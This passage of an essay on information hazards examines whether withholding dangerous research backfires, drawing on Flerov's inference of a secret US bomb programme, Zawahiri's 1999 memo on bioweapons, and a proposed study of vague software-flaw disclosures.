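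The secrecy also led Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, to infer that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. Flerov had helped to discover that uranium can split spontaneously, and the *Physical Review* had published a short report of the work in 1940. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing else on fission. The leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

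It is much less certain that Flerov's letter caused the Soviet programme. In autumn 1941, Soviet spies reported on British plans for a bomb, and the government had this intelligence when it restarted uranium research in September 1942. David Holloway gives the intelligence considerable weight in his history of the Soviet bomb. Breit's committee was also not the only cause of the silence, since physicists who had moved to secret projects would have published little anyway.

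Flerov's inference was still a good one, and he could make it because the silence was sudden. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so anyone who knew the subject could see that the papers had stopped. If the work had been secret from the start, there would have been no gap to notice. An AI laboratory that stops publishing on a subject it has covered regularly is in a similar position, and might reveal less by continuing to publish its harmless results.

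### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

Warnings about a weapon can also lead enemies to consider using it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter later found it on a computer bought in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban. Zawahiri wrote that they had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

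American officials had been saying such things in public. In 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, has argued that exaggerated official warnings helped to interest al-Qaeda in these weapons. The memo is unusually direct evidence for an attention hazard, because the person affected described the effect in a private document.

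Zawahiri's memo attributes al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to American warnings, but this is one man's explanation, written to persuade a colleague to take the weapons seriously. Al-Qaeda had reportedly already shown interest in weapons of mass destruction by trying to buy uranium several years earlier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had also shown in 1995 that a private group could make nerve gas and release it on a subway. Zawahiri might have pursued biological weapons without any American warning, though perhaps later. Lewis and colleagues are right to cite the memo as evidence that warnings can prompt interest, but it does not prove that there would have been no programme without them.

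The warnings may have given al-Qaeda a reason to pursue anthrax weapons, but they did not give it the skill to make them. It recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and began to equip a laboratory in Afghanistan, but there is no good evidence that it ever obtained a strain suitable for an attack, and the American invasion of 2001 disrupted the work.

### Extra readers and extra misusers

This difference between interest and ability limits how far studies of political censorship apply to hazardous research. Anyone who borrows a banned novel can read it, so extra loans are a fair measure of the ban's failure. Most extra readers of a technical idea don't add to the danger, because they can't use it. The relevant number for withholding is how many more people become both able and willing to cause harm.

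Suppose a public row over a withheld paper attracts 100,000 curious people, and one in 50,000 of them could use the idea. The row would add two capable people. If it instead stayed on a specialist forum and reached only 200 new people, but one in 20 of them could use the idea, it would add ten. The forum dispute would be five times as dangerous, despite never making the news, if capable people in both groups were equally likely to want to do harm.

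*Exploring the Streisand Effect* gives a harmless example of such a local scandal. A diving company in the Maldives sued the owners of a popular scuba forum over users' claims that its equipment was unsafe. The lawsuit did not become national news, but divers heard about it, and they were the only people whose opinion mattered to the company. Similarly, hardly anyone noticed the silence on fission in 1942, but Flerov did, and he was the kind of person the Americans wanted to hide their fission research from.

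Withheld research also differs from censored material in how people can get it. Streisand's photograph was online, and the banned books were in other libraries. If a result exists only inside one laboratory, outsiders must steal it or work it out themselves. This makes backfire less likely than in the political studies, if the idea has not already leaked. Suppressing something already posted online is much closer to the cases that researchers have measured.

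The protection is weaker when a hint is enough to rediscover the result. Madhavapeddy found that AI agents located a software flaw from a rough description, and as agents improve, a person may need less skill to turn a rumour into a working method. More of the people a controversy attracts could then use what they hear. The library and Twitter studies count ordinary readers, so they can't show how quickly this is happening.

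Software security offers a more direct way to measure whether suppression backfires. Researchers could compare flaws that companies announced vaguely before a fix was ready with similar flaws that they kept quiet about. They would use decoy servers to count attempted attacks in each group, instead of counting searches or news articles. They would need to match the flaws by severity and by how widely the software was used, since companies may give early warnings mainly about the worst ones. The results would apply best to flaws that attackers can exploit quickly, and less well to ideas that take years to develop.
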